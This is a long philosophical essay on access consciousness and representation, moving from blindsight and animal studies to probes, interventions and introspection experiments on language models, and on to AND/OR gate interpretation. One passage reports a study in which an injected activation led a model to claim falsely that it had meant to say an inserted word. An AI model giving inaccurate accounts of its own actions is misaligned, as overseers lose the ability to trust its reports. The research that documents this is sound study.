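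In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the *global workspace* theory, in which the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and at the same time. They share a workspace with little capacity, so information has to compete to enter it and be broadcast to all the other processes. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues suggested that neurons with long connections, many of them in the frontal and parietal areas, spread the information and keep it active. They also distinguish subliminal information, which is too weak to enter the workspace, from *preconscious* information, which is strong enough but doesn't enter because attention is elsewhere. They call preconscious information accessible, and say it is accessed only once it enters the workspace.

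Michael Tye also uses the word "poised", but for information that stands ready to affect a creature's beliefs and desires directly. Unlike Block, he makes being poised part of his account of experience itself. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), held that information from the senses becomes conscious experience only when it serves as input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. He didn't require the experience to be made up of concepts. A person can, for example, see a shade of blue without having a concept for exactly that shade.

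Robert Kirk requires perceptual information to be *directly active*. It must immediately affect the processes by which a creature interprets and assesses its situation and decides what to do, whether or not those processes call for it. Information that stays in storage until the creature searches for it isn't directly active. Kirk's condition might therefore exclude the super-blindsighter, if the information about the X doesn't affect his decisions until he prompts himself.

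| Condition | What the information must reach | Ready for use, or already having an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Access consciousness, as Block first defined it | Reasoning and the rational control of action and speech | Ready |
| Direct availability | The control of a wide range of behaviour | Ready |
| Global workspace | Many specialised processes at once | Already broadcast |
| Tye's poised content | Beliefs and desires | Ready |
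| Evans's condition | A thinker that applies concepts | Already serving as input |
| Kirk's direct activity | Processes that assess and decide | Already acting |

The differences matter most for animals and young children. A creature might make decisions without having concepts in Evans's sense, and so meet Kirk's condition but not Evans's.

### Is blindsight just very poor sight?

All these comparisons assume that GY lacks the kind of access that sighted people have. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that blindsight patients see the stimuli consciously, but that their vision is so poor and strange that they are reluctant to call it seeing.

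His argument uses signal detection theory. Suppose that on every trial the visual system produces a signal of some strength. Without a light, the strength varies randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With a light, it varies by the same amount around 2. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, *d′*, which here is 2. A person who has to answer yes or no says "yes" when the signal is stronger than some *criterion*. A person who knows that the light came in one of two intervals can simply choose the interval with the stronger signal, and so doesn't need a criterion. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the chance of choosing correctly is

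Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

| Criterion | Says "yes" to a light | Says "yes" to no light | Chooses the right interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, halfway between the averages | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| 3, much more cautious | 16% | 0.1% | 92% |

The cautious person says "no" to most of the lights, but this caution doesn't change how often they choose the right interval. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY was about this cautious in yes-or-no tasks, with a criterion two standard deviations above the neutral point. For moving stimuli, his caution explained why he often said "no" to stimuli but still chose correctly.

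It didn't fully explain his responses to static stimuli. GY's sensitivity appeared higher in the two-interval task than in the yes-or-no task, even after allowing for the factor of √2. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar difference in two macaques with damage to V1 on one side. They found none when they presented faint stimuli to the animals' intact side. This suggests that some information can guide a forced choice but not a judgement about whether anything is there.

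Phillips replies that GY's criterion may have varied from trial to trial. In the example above, if the criterion varies with a standard deviation of 1, a sensitivity of 2 will appear as 2/√(1 + 1²), or about 1.41, in the yes-or-no task, while performance in the two-interval task stays the same. Michel and Lau ask why this should happen only with static stimuli. They suggest that GY sometimes experiences movement and can use that experience to keep his criterion steady, but has no such experience of static stimuli.

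Navindra Persaud and colleagues used weaker stimuli on GY's good side so that he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, so he wasn't simply more cautious there, but his bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

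Phillips argues that equal performance doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver may be as good as anyone at telling when a traffic light means stop, but do it by the position of the light. In the same way, GY might have different experiences on the two sides of his visual field and judge them by different criteria. Michel and Lau accept that patients sometimes experience something, but reply that a vague sense that something is there can't explain how a patient knows which way a line is tilted. *Lights from the Dark* (2017) describes a patient, SL, who discriminated the orientation of moving stripes above chance, although she reported only a sensation that something had appeared.

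Other evidence supports Phillips's view of moving stimuli. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested whether SL could tell if a bar was moving up or down. With stimuli that were easy to discriminate, she was right on 47 per cent of the trials on which she reported no experience, which is no better than guessing. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* (2023) reports a close link between awareness and performance in another patient, ST, who judged the direction of movement. But Michel and Lau base their case mainly on static or slow stimuli with low contrast, and the dispute about those remains open.

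Availability depends less on whether GY has an experience than on what he can do with the information. In another experiment, Persaud and Cowey asked him where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. When the pattern had high contrast, he wrongly chose its actual location 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when they asked where it *had* appeared (64 per cent). They concluded that the information must be unconscious, because otherwise he would have used it to avoid that location. Phillips suggests that GY may instead have answered as usual except when he thought he saw the pattern, which was almost never.

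Phillips also asks why information that is available for a slow, voluntary choice shouldn't be available for more flexible uses. This question raises a problem for the claim that GY's information is available only to a part of his brain. GY, the whole person, understands the instructions and chooses to press a key, and the information about the pattern helps him choose the right one. It would be more accurate to say that the information is available to GY for a forced guess, but that he can't readily use it for much else.

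### Having access to a representation

Defining representation in terms of access by the whole system appears to be circular. We identify the whole system as the one that reasons, reports and acts rationally, and all of these abilities involve representation. Reasoning leads from some contents to others, reporting is saying that something is the case, and rational action depends on what the agent believes and wants.

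Block can reasonably reply that he is defining access to representations, not representation itself. His definition mentions "a representation of its content", and he says that the brains of blindsight patients represent some information about what is in the blind field. A definition can also be useful without avoiding every related notion. Stoljar says that his definitions needn't be reductive, meaning they needn't explain access in terms of something more basic.

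This reply rules out access as a general criterion of representation. If only accessible states could represent, GY's visual system would represent nothing about the spot. But that system has pathways that plausibly exist because they helped his ancestors respond to moving things, and when GY guesses wrong, the cause may be an error in those pathways. The definition based on functions can therefore count the state as a representation, and Block can start from that definition or another one. He can then use access to distinguish what GY's brain represents from what is represented *for GY*.

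The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* takes a similar view. It treats the activity in a simple reflex, such as blinking at a bright light, as only a signal, but says that neurons in the visual system represent edges and make this information available to the next stage. Only some of these representations reach a central arena, where the animal can compare them with its memories and information from its other senses. For example, we think about objects, not the photons that reach our eyes. The essay doesn't fully explain how representation begins, because it says the circuits that interpret neural patterns are sensitive to their *meaning*.

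We might avoid the circularity by describing the central arena in purely causal terms. Chalmers thinks computational or neural mechanisms can explain reporting and access, which *A systematic approach to answering the easy problems of consciousness* (Zhang, 2026) lists among his "easy problems". The global workspace theory offers a possible mechanism, since a physiologist could establish that activity spreads from one area to many others without first deciding what that activity represents. The arena also doesn't need a reader at its centre. Dennett calls consciousness "cerebral celebrity", meaning that a content becomes conscious by gaining influence throughout the brain, not by appearing before an inner audience.

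But broadcasting is too weak a criterion for representation. Blood carries adrenaline to nearly every organ, and many of them respond at once. Requiring receivers to have the function of responding doesn't exclude adrenaline, because the heart and liver have that function. Requiring signals to compete for a workspace with limited capacity would probably exclude it, but limited capacity seems to explain why we can't attend to everything at once, not why a signal is about anything. If we instead require receivers to reason or decide, we need an account of reasoning and deciding that doesn't rely on representation.

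### Animals that can't tell us what they see

Requiring spoken reports would exclude every animal without language, but researchers can train animals to give an equivalent response. Weiskrantz describes a study in which Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys with V1 removed on one side. The monkeys were very good at locating lights in their blind field. The researchers then used the intact field to train them to press a special panel when no light appeared. When a light appeared in the blind field, the monkeys consistently pressed the "no light" panel.

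Pressing the panel looks like the monkey's way of saying "I saw nothing", but the monkeys had learned to use it in trials with lights in the intact field, and might have pressed it because a light in the blind field looked too different from those. Yoshida and Isa partly addressed this problem by using the same stimuli in both tasks and measuring sensitivity separately from caution. Their method doesn't reveal whether the monkeys experienced anything, but it shows that scientists can investigate how an animal can use information even if it can't describe what it sees.

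The Transmitter suggests working out what an animal *can't* think about. A nematode worm can't think about distant objects because it can't detect them, and a lamprey can't think about types of object because its brain has too few processing stages to extract them. This helps when the information is missing altogether, but a frog's optic nerve does carry information about small moving things. To find out whether that information is available for more than snapping, an experimenter could try to teach frogs that a moving dot on one side of a tank means there is shelter on the other side. A frog that learned to go to the shelter would be using the sight of the dot for something other than catching food. A frog that only went on snapping might lack access to the information for this purpose, or might just be bad at learning where to find shelter.

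## Language models: probes, interventions and self-reports

An experimenter studying what a frog can do with the sight of a dot has to rely on recordings from a few cells and on the frog's behaviour. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read every internal value, change any of them and run the same input again. They can therefore apply several definitions of availability to one system and see where the results differ.

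A *language model* is a network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. For each token in its input, it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to these numbers. The numbers at a given layer are the network's *activations*. After the last layer, the numbers determine a probability for every possible next token. The model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the input and repeating the process.

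### What probes find

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of what the network is processing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. If a probe can tell from one layer's activations which language a new sentence is in, that layer carries information about the language.

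Probes are decoders like Kamitani and Tong's, so they too may succeed because of what they themselves learn. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to check for this, in which each word is given a random label and the probe is trained to predict the labels. The network was never given these labels, so the probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech 97 per cent of the time, but one also gets 93 per cent of the random labels right and the other only 71 per cent. The second probe is better evidence about the network, because memorisation could explain more of the first one's success. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes often did well on the random labels too.

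A control task doesn't test whether the network uses what the probe finds. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 with *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the pattern the probe relied on from the activations, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer recover the property. Then they checked whether the network's predictions had changed. Hu and colleagues report that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily match the property's importance for the network's behaviour.

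A probe may also detect a property other than the one its designers intended. Yetman discusses an example from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes were right between 72.2 and 97.3 per cent of the time, depending on the set of statements. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases below chance. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

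### A network trained on Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network like a small language model on millions of lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Given the start of a game, the best version of the network continued with a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game's possible lines of play, it still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on games from the full range.

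Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to recover the contents of each square from the activations. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues succeeded with a linear probe by classifying each square as empty, "mine" (held by the player about to move) or "yours" (held by the opponent), instead of empty, black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. But a disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. This has the same structure as XOR, so a linear probe can't work out the colour from the turn and the ownership. Whether the board was linearly readable therefore depended on how the researchers described it.

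Nanda and colleagues also changed the activations so that one square flipped from "yours" to "mine". The network then predicted moves consistent with the altered board. But it doesn't use the board equally throughout a game. Near the end, when almost every empty square is a legal move, the network often computes its next move before the board. A probe could still find the board in the later layers, but the information may arrive there too late to affect the move.

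### Conditions for representation in a network

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets out three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which Harding tests with a probe. Second, the rest of the network must use that information to perform its task, so removing it should make the network perform worse. Third, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property, so changing them to indicate the wrong value should make the network behave as if that value were correct. Because one change can affect several kinds of information, Harding also checks that probes for other properties give roughly the same results as before. The Othello network seems to meet the third condition, since after Nanda's change it chose moves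 for a board that didn't match the game.

Yetman proposes that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it, but Yetman doesn't require it to be successful. For example, someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map.

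Yetman uses these conditions to argue against the view that language models are just look-up tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12, whereas the Othello network handled sequences that weren't in its training data. Yetman also cites an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave a model 60 examples of colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the experimenters shuffled the pairs. They then gave every colour a new code but preserved the relations between colours. The model scored 36 per cent, although it was unlikely to have seen those pairs before. It was still wrong most of the time, but stored pairs wouldn't explain why it did as well with the new codes. Yetman concludes that representations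 explain some of what language models do, and leaves open whether those representations are about the world or only about text.

Yetman argues that if a small linear probe can extract some information, a larger and more complex network must be able to as well, just as an adult can follow clues that a child can follow. This step in Yetman's account is weak because, as with brains, even if the network could have learned to extract the information, its present connections may not do so.

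Intervention is a better test, and Yetman uses it too. Changing a state should change behaviour in a way that is relevant to the state's content. We can restate this condition causally to avoid its apparent circularity. If we put the activations into the state they are usually in when a square is mine, the output should become what it usually is when that square is mine. This version doesn't mention a reader, but the tree meets it too, since a trunk without its outer rings bends more like a younger one. Yetman could deny that bending is behaviour, but would then have to explain what behaviour is.

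The definition based on functions can supply what is missing. Training kept the network's connections because they helped it predict moves, and they helped because certain activations matched the board. Nothing similar is true of the tree's rings. But the definition leaves the same uncertainty here as it did with the frog. The network has only ever received lists of moves, so we might say that its states represent discs on squares, or only which moves can follow which.

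Interventions also don't directly show what a state does. Hu and colleagues note that suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, partly because it also disturbs other circuits, yet birds that permanently lose the region recover. In language models, removing a component can instead understate its role, because later components partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state which operation a component performs, and to predict where and when changing it should have effects and what it should leave unchanged. These predictions would help distinguish a state that stores the board from one that merely helps the network compute it.

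### Reports about injected concepts

Language models often produce sentences about their own thoughts, but they could have learned these from human writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used *concept injection* to test whether such sentences ever depend on what is happening inside the model. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models in the study.

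Lindsey first found a pattern of activations for a word such as "dust" by recording the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about dust and subtracting the average for requests about other words. In a separate conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern for a word to the model's activations while it responded. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept.

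At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting anything but then wrote that the ocean was calm. The injected information influenced its words but not its answer to the question, much as GY's information about the spot could guide a guess but not a report of seeing it.

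Lindsey tested some less interesting explanations. To check whether injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which it would normally answer "no". The number of positive answers didn't increase. The pattern might also make the model more likely to mention the word, and reporting an injection would give it the opportunity. Another version of the experiment gave the model a different opportunity by asking it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected injections in 9 of 50 trials. Random patterns, which had to be much stronger to have any effect, led to reports in 9 of 100 trials. The wording of the question matters too. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept.

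Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

1. **Accuracy.** The report is correct.
2. **Grounding.** It depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
3. **Internality.** The model doesn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model internally registers that it is in the state before or while reporting it.

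The fourth requirement rules out a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because someone has stimulated the units that produce that word. Lindsey's evidence that a model meets this requirement is indirect. A model that first answers whether there is an injected thought must have processed the concept further instead of just naming it, but Lindsey didn't identify the internal state that registers the injection. Since the requirement mentions representation, including it in a definition of representation would make the definition circular.

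A simple mechanism might be enough to detect an injection. Lindsey suggests that part of the network compares activations with what is normal in the context, like the error units in the simulated network for recognising salt. This would make a mismatch available to the model even if it had no general ability to inspect its own states.

Another experiment tested reports about intentions. Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but inserted an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. It more often said it had meant to say "bread" if Lindsey had injected the activation pattern for "bread" while it was reading the sentence, but not if the injection came only after the inserted answer. The report therefore depended partly on the model's earlier activations, which here led it to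 report falsely on what it had done. This effect was strongest with injections at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injections, which suggests that several narrow mechanisms are involved rather than one general ability.

How impressive the results are depends on what we count as introspection. Siyuan Song and colleagues argue against definitions that require only a causal connection between a state and an accurate report, since a model could meet them by reading its own transcript, which anyone else could also read. They require a process more reliable than any that an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same or fewer resources. Lindsey finds this definition more convincing, but it makes whether a system introspects depend partly on what an outsider could do. Song and colleagues also criticised earlier evidence that models know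 their own behaviour especially well. They found that models were good at predicting the outputs of similar models, and that this similarity could explain how well they predicted their own.

Lindsey also admits that the models never encounter injections in training, that the study used few different prompts, and that an injected pattern may mean something other than the intended word. The results show that some reports depend on internal states, but not how often a model's ordinary remarks about itself depend on them.

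### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another study from Anthropic, looked for states that a model could report without anyone injecting them. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds out which words an activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later. Let h_ℓ,t be the activations at layer ℓ for the token at position t. A small change to them affects the final activations at that position and at every later position t′. The researchers average these effects over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

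J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The table of numbers J_ℓ stands in for all the layers after ℓ. The network's last step, W_U, then turns the result into a score for each token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" adjusts the scale and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging finds patterns that tend to make a word more likely in many contexts, not just the present one. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the activations they can build from a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer.

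When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activations contained the patterns for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap succeeded on 70 per cent of 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step.

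Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether any pattern that carried the same information would have the same effect. They found patterns for the intermediate steps without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the J-space. Most of the information a probe could find was therefore outside the part on which the answer mainly depended.

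Two further experiments distinguish between information being readable, being used and being ready for report. In one, the model read eight passages in languages that the text didn't name. In the other, it read eleven passages with lines of roughly fixed width. In both, the researchers gave the model different tasks and swapped the name of the language or the number of characters in a line.

| Task | Does the language or number appear in the lens? | Does swapping it change the result? |
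|---|---|---|
| Continue a Spanish passage | Yes | No |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | No |
| Name the language, or a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text, with line breaks in the right places | No | No |
| State how long a line is | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |

Every task in the table requires information about the language or the line length. To continue the text, the model uses this information in a form outside the J-space. A probe for the word "Spanish" would succeed during the first task, but it would find a different state from the one that keeps the model writing in Spanish. For line length, asking a question brings the number into the J-space, so the same information becomes ready for report only when the task requires it.

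Another experiment resembles the one in which GY had to say where a pattern had *not* appeared. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was asked to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country. But when asked for a different country, the model wrongly named France about five times as often as before. Naming a country and avoiding its name seem to depend on different states, even though both require information about the same country.

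The evidence that J-space patterns are available for many purposes is more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in questions about different properties, such as a country's capital or language. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right answer for the new item, and 101 did when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. This may be because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or because its patterns for numbers don't match the ones the lens finds, but the swaps don't distinguish between these explanations.

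### Is it a workspace?

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two founders of the neural version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They also identify important differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and Dehaene and Naccache don't think the study has fully demonstrated this in a model. Signals in a brain also travel in loops that keep a state active, whereas a language model passes them forward through its layers once for each token. The model's twenty-five active words seem like a lot compared with the three or four items that people can hold in mind, although later analyses suggested that the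 words express only about six ideas.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that the models have some representations with special access to report and reasoning. They are less sure that these belong to a unified stream, let alone a workspace. Different representations might influence later layers through separate mechanisms. They also point out that the lens would tend to select patterns with large effects, so the unusual influence of its patterns is weaker evidence for a shared workspace than it seems. This objection doesn't explain why swapping a language changes some tasks and not others, which is better evidence of a real division within the model.

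None of this work claims to have shown that language models have subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. Dehaene and Naccache think the models meet their criterion of global availability and show early signs of self-monitoring, but advise caution in comparing them with people, partly because the models lack a body and lasting memories of events. Butlin and colleagues call the study the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the internal mechanisms of language models, but remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the method and gives an example on an open model, concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

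### What the researcher still chooses

The Jacobian lens partly solves a problem with decoding. Someone who trains a probe has to guess how the network uses its internal states, but the lens derives this from the network's own later layers. Its calculation is causal throughout and doesn't require any part of the network to understand anything. The lens still only approximates how the later layers use those states, because it treats the states' effects as linear and averages them over prompts that the researchers selected.

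Researchers also choose which effects to measure. Gurnee and colleagues were looking for information that the model could report, so they measured how states affect the words it is likely to say across many contexts. Someone studying layout could instead look for the states that determine where lines end. Line length would then count as available even when no number appeared in the J-space. Both accounts would be right about the network, but "available" would mean something different in each.

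Choosing a vocabulary raises a similar difficulty. The lens has one pattern per token, so "Dog", "dog" and the French "chien" may each have their own, while "sheepdog" may have none. Butlin and colleagues warn that a model's own concepts may not divide up this way. A concept missing from the lens may be unavailable to the model, or it may just lack a single token. Hu and colleagues point out that even methods that learn their categories from the activations don't find a unique set, so they recommend treating the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. Comparing interventions on different candidate vocabularies can show that one predicts the network's behaviour better than another, just as labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" made it possible to find the Othello board with a linear probe.

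Finally, we have to decide where the system ends. Lindsey excludes reports that a model bases on its own earlier output, which makes sense for introspection. But a model can also solve a problem by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. That result is outside the system if the system is the network during a single pass through its layers, but part of the system's memory if the system includes the conversation so far. Knowing all of the network's activations and connections wouldn't settle which of these to call "the system itself".

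Requiring a function doesn't remove these choices either. Training preserved the states that control line breaks because they improved the model's predictions, and it presumably preserved many J-space states for the same reason. By the functional definition, the information in both is available to the network. The experiments also show a difference between information that can serve many tasks and information confined to a few. Researchers can measure this difference without assuming an inner reader, but they still have to say how many tasks, and which ones, are enough.

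## A gate that computes AND or OR: whether availability depends on an interpreter

If researchers have to choose which tasks count, availability may not be a fact about the system alone. The same doubt arises for a device much simpler than a language model. It has two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

To say what this device computes, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1 ("true") and which for 0 ("false"):

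| Input a | Input b | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If 5 volts means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If 0 volts means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same device computes OR. Campero and colleagues, who take the example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak and others, conclude that whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate depends on how a downstream user interprets the voltages.

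Further experiments on the device wouldn't settle whether it computes AND or OR. When an animal's choice matched both the timing and the number of some spikes, reversing each in turn showed which one the choice followed. But the gate's table already covers every possible input, and both labellings fit all of it. Tracing every transistor wouldn't give an engineer a reason to favour AND over OR either.

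### Why this matters for theories of consciousness

Many theories explain conscious experience by what the brain represents, and usually also assume that a person's experience doesn't depend on how anyone else interprets their brain. Campero and colleagues point out that these two commitments are hard to combine if, as Cao holds, a representation needs a downstream user.

Suppose someone experiences a light and a sound as occurring together because part of their brain computes AND. If a scientist's choice of labels determined whether that part computes AND or OR, that choice would also determine what the person experiences, which is absurd. A theory could instead attribute the experience to a later part of the brain that uses the signals as an AND. But then the theory relies on a user after all, and it has to explain why that part uses them as an AND and not an OR.

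A related problem is that two copies of the device could go through exactly the same voltages while computing different functions, one serving as an AND gate and the other as an OR gate. Many people think that experience depends only on what actually happens in a brain. The philosopher Colin Klein points out that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking cells that would otherwise have fired, not cells that would have stayed silent anyway. If experience does depend only on actual activity, two brains with the same activity would have the same experience even if they computed different things.

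Not everyone shares this intuition, and Campero and colleagues note that a silent unit in a network can carry information too. But if the intuition is right, experience can't depend on availability alone. The information in a trained bee's memory is available because of what the bee would do if it met hexanol again, even if it never does.

### Meaning that depends on an observer

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes features that things have regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mass, from features that depend on people's attitudes, such as being money. He puts computation in the second group, so on his view the device isn't an AND gate or an OR gate until someone treats it as one.

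Hilary Putnam argued, even more radically, that we can match the successive states of almost any object, such as a rock, to the steps of almost any computation. The usual reply is that matching a single run isn't enough. A rock whose states we have matched to 3 × 3 = 9 doesn't multiply unless it would also have given the right answer for other numbers. We can extend Putnam's argument to meet this demand, but only by grouping the rock's states in very artificial ways.

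The gate is a better example than the rock because both labellings are simple and work for every input. It also shows that an observer can choose only among the few descriptions that the device's behaviour allows. No labelling of the wires makes the device compute XOR, because one output voltage occurs in three of the four input cases and the other in only one, whereas XOR gives each answer in two.

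Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, takes a view of machines close to Searle's. He describes a "Weather Rock" that hangs from a tree at an Australian club, with a sign explaining that if the rock is wet it is raining, and if it is swinging it is windy. Any rock gets wet in the rain, but Müller counts this one as a representation *for us* because we use it to find out about the weather. He says the same of the metal strip that measures temperature in a thermostat. On his view, a robot's internal map likewise helps its programmers but means nothing to the robot. He leaves open whether anything could represent because of a function it has in its own right, and suggests that an evolutionary function may be just one among many.

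The gate's dependence on an interpreter doesn't show that all representation depends on observers. Someone who interprets 5 volts as "true" must already be able to think about voltages and truth. If those thoughts were about something only because another observer interpreted them, that observer's thoughts would need a further observer, and so on. Searle avoids this regress by holding that the thoughts of conscious beings have meaning in their own right. So even on his view, the walker's memory of the way home doesn't depend on an interpreter the way the gate's function does.

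### Meaning that depends on what we want to explain

Frances Egan appeals to the purposes of an explanation instead of the observer's interpretation. On her *deflationary* account, a theory in neuroscience consists of a causal or mathematical description of what happens in the brain. Saying that a state represents an edge or a fly is a "gloss" that connects this description to the ability scientists want to explain. She defends this account in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

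*What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (Middlebrooks, 2025) records a discussion in which Egan applies the account to the frog. A long chain of causes leads from the pond through the eye and brain to the tongue. Saying that a state in the frog represents a fly picks out the part of this chain that matters for explaining how frogs catch prey, and lets us call the state accurate or inaccurate. Egan thinks this explains why scientists talk about representations in the brain but not in the gut. We want to see how the brain's outputs make sense given its inputs, but we don't expect that of digestion.

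Critics such as William Ramsey and Karen Neander say that this position is unstable. If "representation" is only a useful label, Egan seems to agree with those who say that brains contain no real representations. If it is more than that, she has to define it, just as other theorists must.

Her account implies that whether a state in the frog's eye is *about* flies depends on what we are trying to explain, although whether it can affect the frog's tongue is a fact about the frog. Whether information about flies is available to the frog would then depend partly on the frog and partly on how we choose to describe it.

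### Looking at what the wires connect to

Another way to choose between AND and OR is to look beyond the device. Oron Shagrir has argued that a physical system can fit several computational descriptions at once, and that the content of its states, which depends partly on the system's surroundings, determines which description is relevant. Gualtiero Piccinini also considers the system's wider context, but he appeals to its functions and causal connections, not to what its states mean. The difference matters because a definition of availability would be circular if it had to assume content.

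Suppose the device controls the door of a bank vault. Turning either of two keys puts 5 volts on that key's input wire, and 5 volts at the output draws back the bolt. We would naturally call this an AND gate, since the door opens if both keys have been turned. If we let 0 volts mean 1, we can still call it an OR gate, since the door stays shut if the first key *or* the second hasn't been turned. But once the wires connect to keys and a bolt, both labels describe the same arrangement in different words. The example therefore shows only that we can't find the meaning by examining the gate alone, not that an observer has to supply it.

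However, the uncertainty may return for the wider system. If we add more gates and the larger circuit still begins and ends with wires, we can swap the labels 0 and 1 on every wire. Every AND gate then becomes an OR gate and every OR gate an AND gate, and the description is still consistent. Some functions stay the same after the swap. If a circuit's output is at 5 volts exactly when at least two of its three inputs are at 5 volts, it computes "most of the inputs are 1" on either labelling, but it still doesn't determine what a 1 is about.

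Connecting the circuit to the world settles more of the interpretation, but not all of it. The 5 volts on the first wire carry information about whether someone has turned the key and, if the manager has the only key, about whether the manager is at work. We could choose the key by appealing to the gate's function, but that function comes from the designers' intentions, which are themselves representations. For brains, the definition based on functions appeals instead to natural selection and learning, but it has the same difficulty choosing between *food* and *small dark moving thing*.

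This is a smaller problem than the one with AND and OR. A frog's cell could have signalled an insect by falling silent instead of firing, if the rest of the frog had evolved to snap when the cell did so. The frog's actual connections, and the history that preserved them, determine which code it uses, whether or not a scientist ever studies it. On this view, availability depends on the inner state's connections and history as well as the state itself, but not on an observer.

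### Information inside the system

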